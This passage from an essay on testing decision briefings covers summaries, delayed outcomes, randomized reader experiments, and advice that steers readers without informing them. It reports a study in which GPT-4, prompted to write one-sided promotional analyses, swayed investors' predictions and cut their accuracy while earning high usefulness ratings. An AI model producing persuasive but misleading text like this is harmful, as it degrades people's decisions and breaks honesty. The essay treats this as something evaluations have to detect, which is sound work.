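A summary would save the expert time, but it would be a poor basis for judging the briefing because it might omit the same facts. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites research in which summaries made human assessors faster with little loss of accuracy, but warns that summaries can also distort an evaluation.

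The results of a decision can also take a long time to appear, and waiting longer doesn't always make the answer clearer. In *Earnings2Insights*, one system's readers were the most accurate after a day, another's after a week and a third's after a month. A developer would have to decide in advance which date matters to the reader. For some decisions, an early result can stand in for the final one. A diver's inspection the next morning would show whether the girder was cracked, long before anyone could add up the effects of closing the bridge. For other decisions, developers can use old cases whose results they already know, or simulate the consequences.

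A cabinet decides on a particular war only once, so a test could instead ask several hundred officials to each decide on an invented one. Randomly assigning them different versions of the briefing would show which version led to better choices on average. The earlier figures on seductive details suggest how many readers this would take. If irrelevant material lowered the share who chose correctly from 80% to 68%, the test would need about 200 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the share fell only to 75%, it would need about 1,100 per version. The results would still be an approximation, because the readers would not be presidents and would risk nothing by choosing badly.

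### Steering a reader without informing him

Suppose Draft C contains only the sentence "Leave the bridge open tonight." On a night when the alarm is silent, a minister who follows it scores as well as one who reads Draft B. But he learns nothing about the girder and cannot tell if the advice is wrong.

Text can also move people in the wrong direction. In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues asked eight finance students and five professionals to predict share prices from neutral summaries of earnings calls. The participants then read either a professional analyst's report or an analysis that GPT-4 had written to support one side, and could revise their predictions. They changed 29% of their predictions after reading GPT-4's text and 26% after reading the analysts' reports. Accuracy fell from about 61% to 45% among both students and professionals.

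The researchers had picked 75 pairs of texts that made a forecasting model change its prediction, so the drop is probably larger than it would be with ordinary reports. Still, these texts would have scored well on both the number of minds changed and the students' ratings. The students gave their highest usefulness rating, 4.20 out of 5, to a version in which GPT-4 wrote as a promoter, and gave the analysts' reports only 3.43. The professionals preferred the analysts' reports, but the promotional version also swayed them. They changed about a third of their predictions after reading it, roughly twice as many as after GPT-4's plainer analysis.

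Scoring the quality of the choice catches a text that misleads people, but it can't detect Draft C when its advice happens to be right. To detect it, the tester could tell the minister after he chooses that another bridge stands next to this one, and ask him to choose again. Closing then costs only 2, which makes it the better choice even though the alarm is silent. A reader of Draft B might work this out, particularly if the draft explains how reliable the alarm is, but Draft C doesn't give its reader the information to do so.

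Testers could also ask readers to estimate the chance of a crack and compare their answers with the expert's 1.4%. Or they could add a wrong recommendation to some copies of Draft B and count how many readers use the silent alarm to overrule it.
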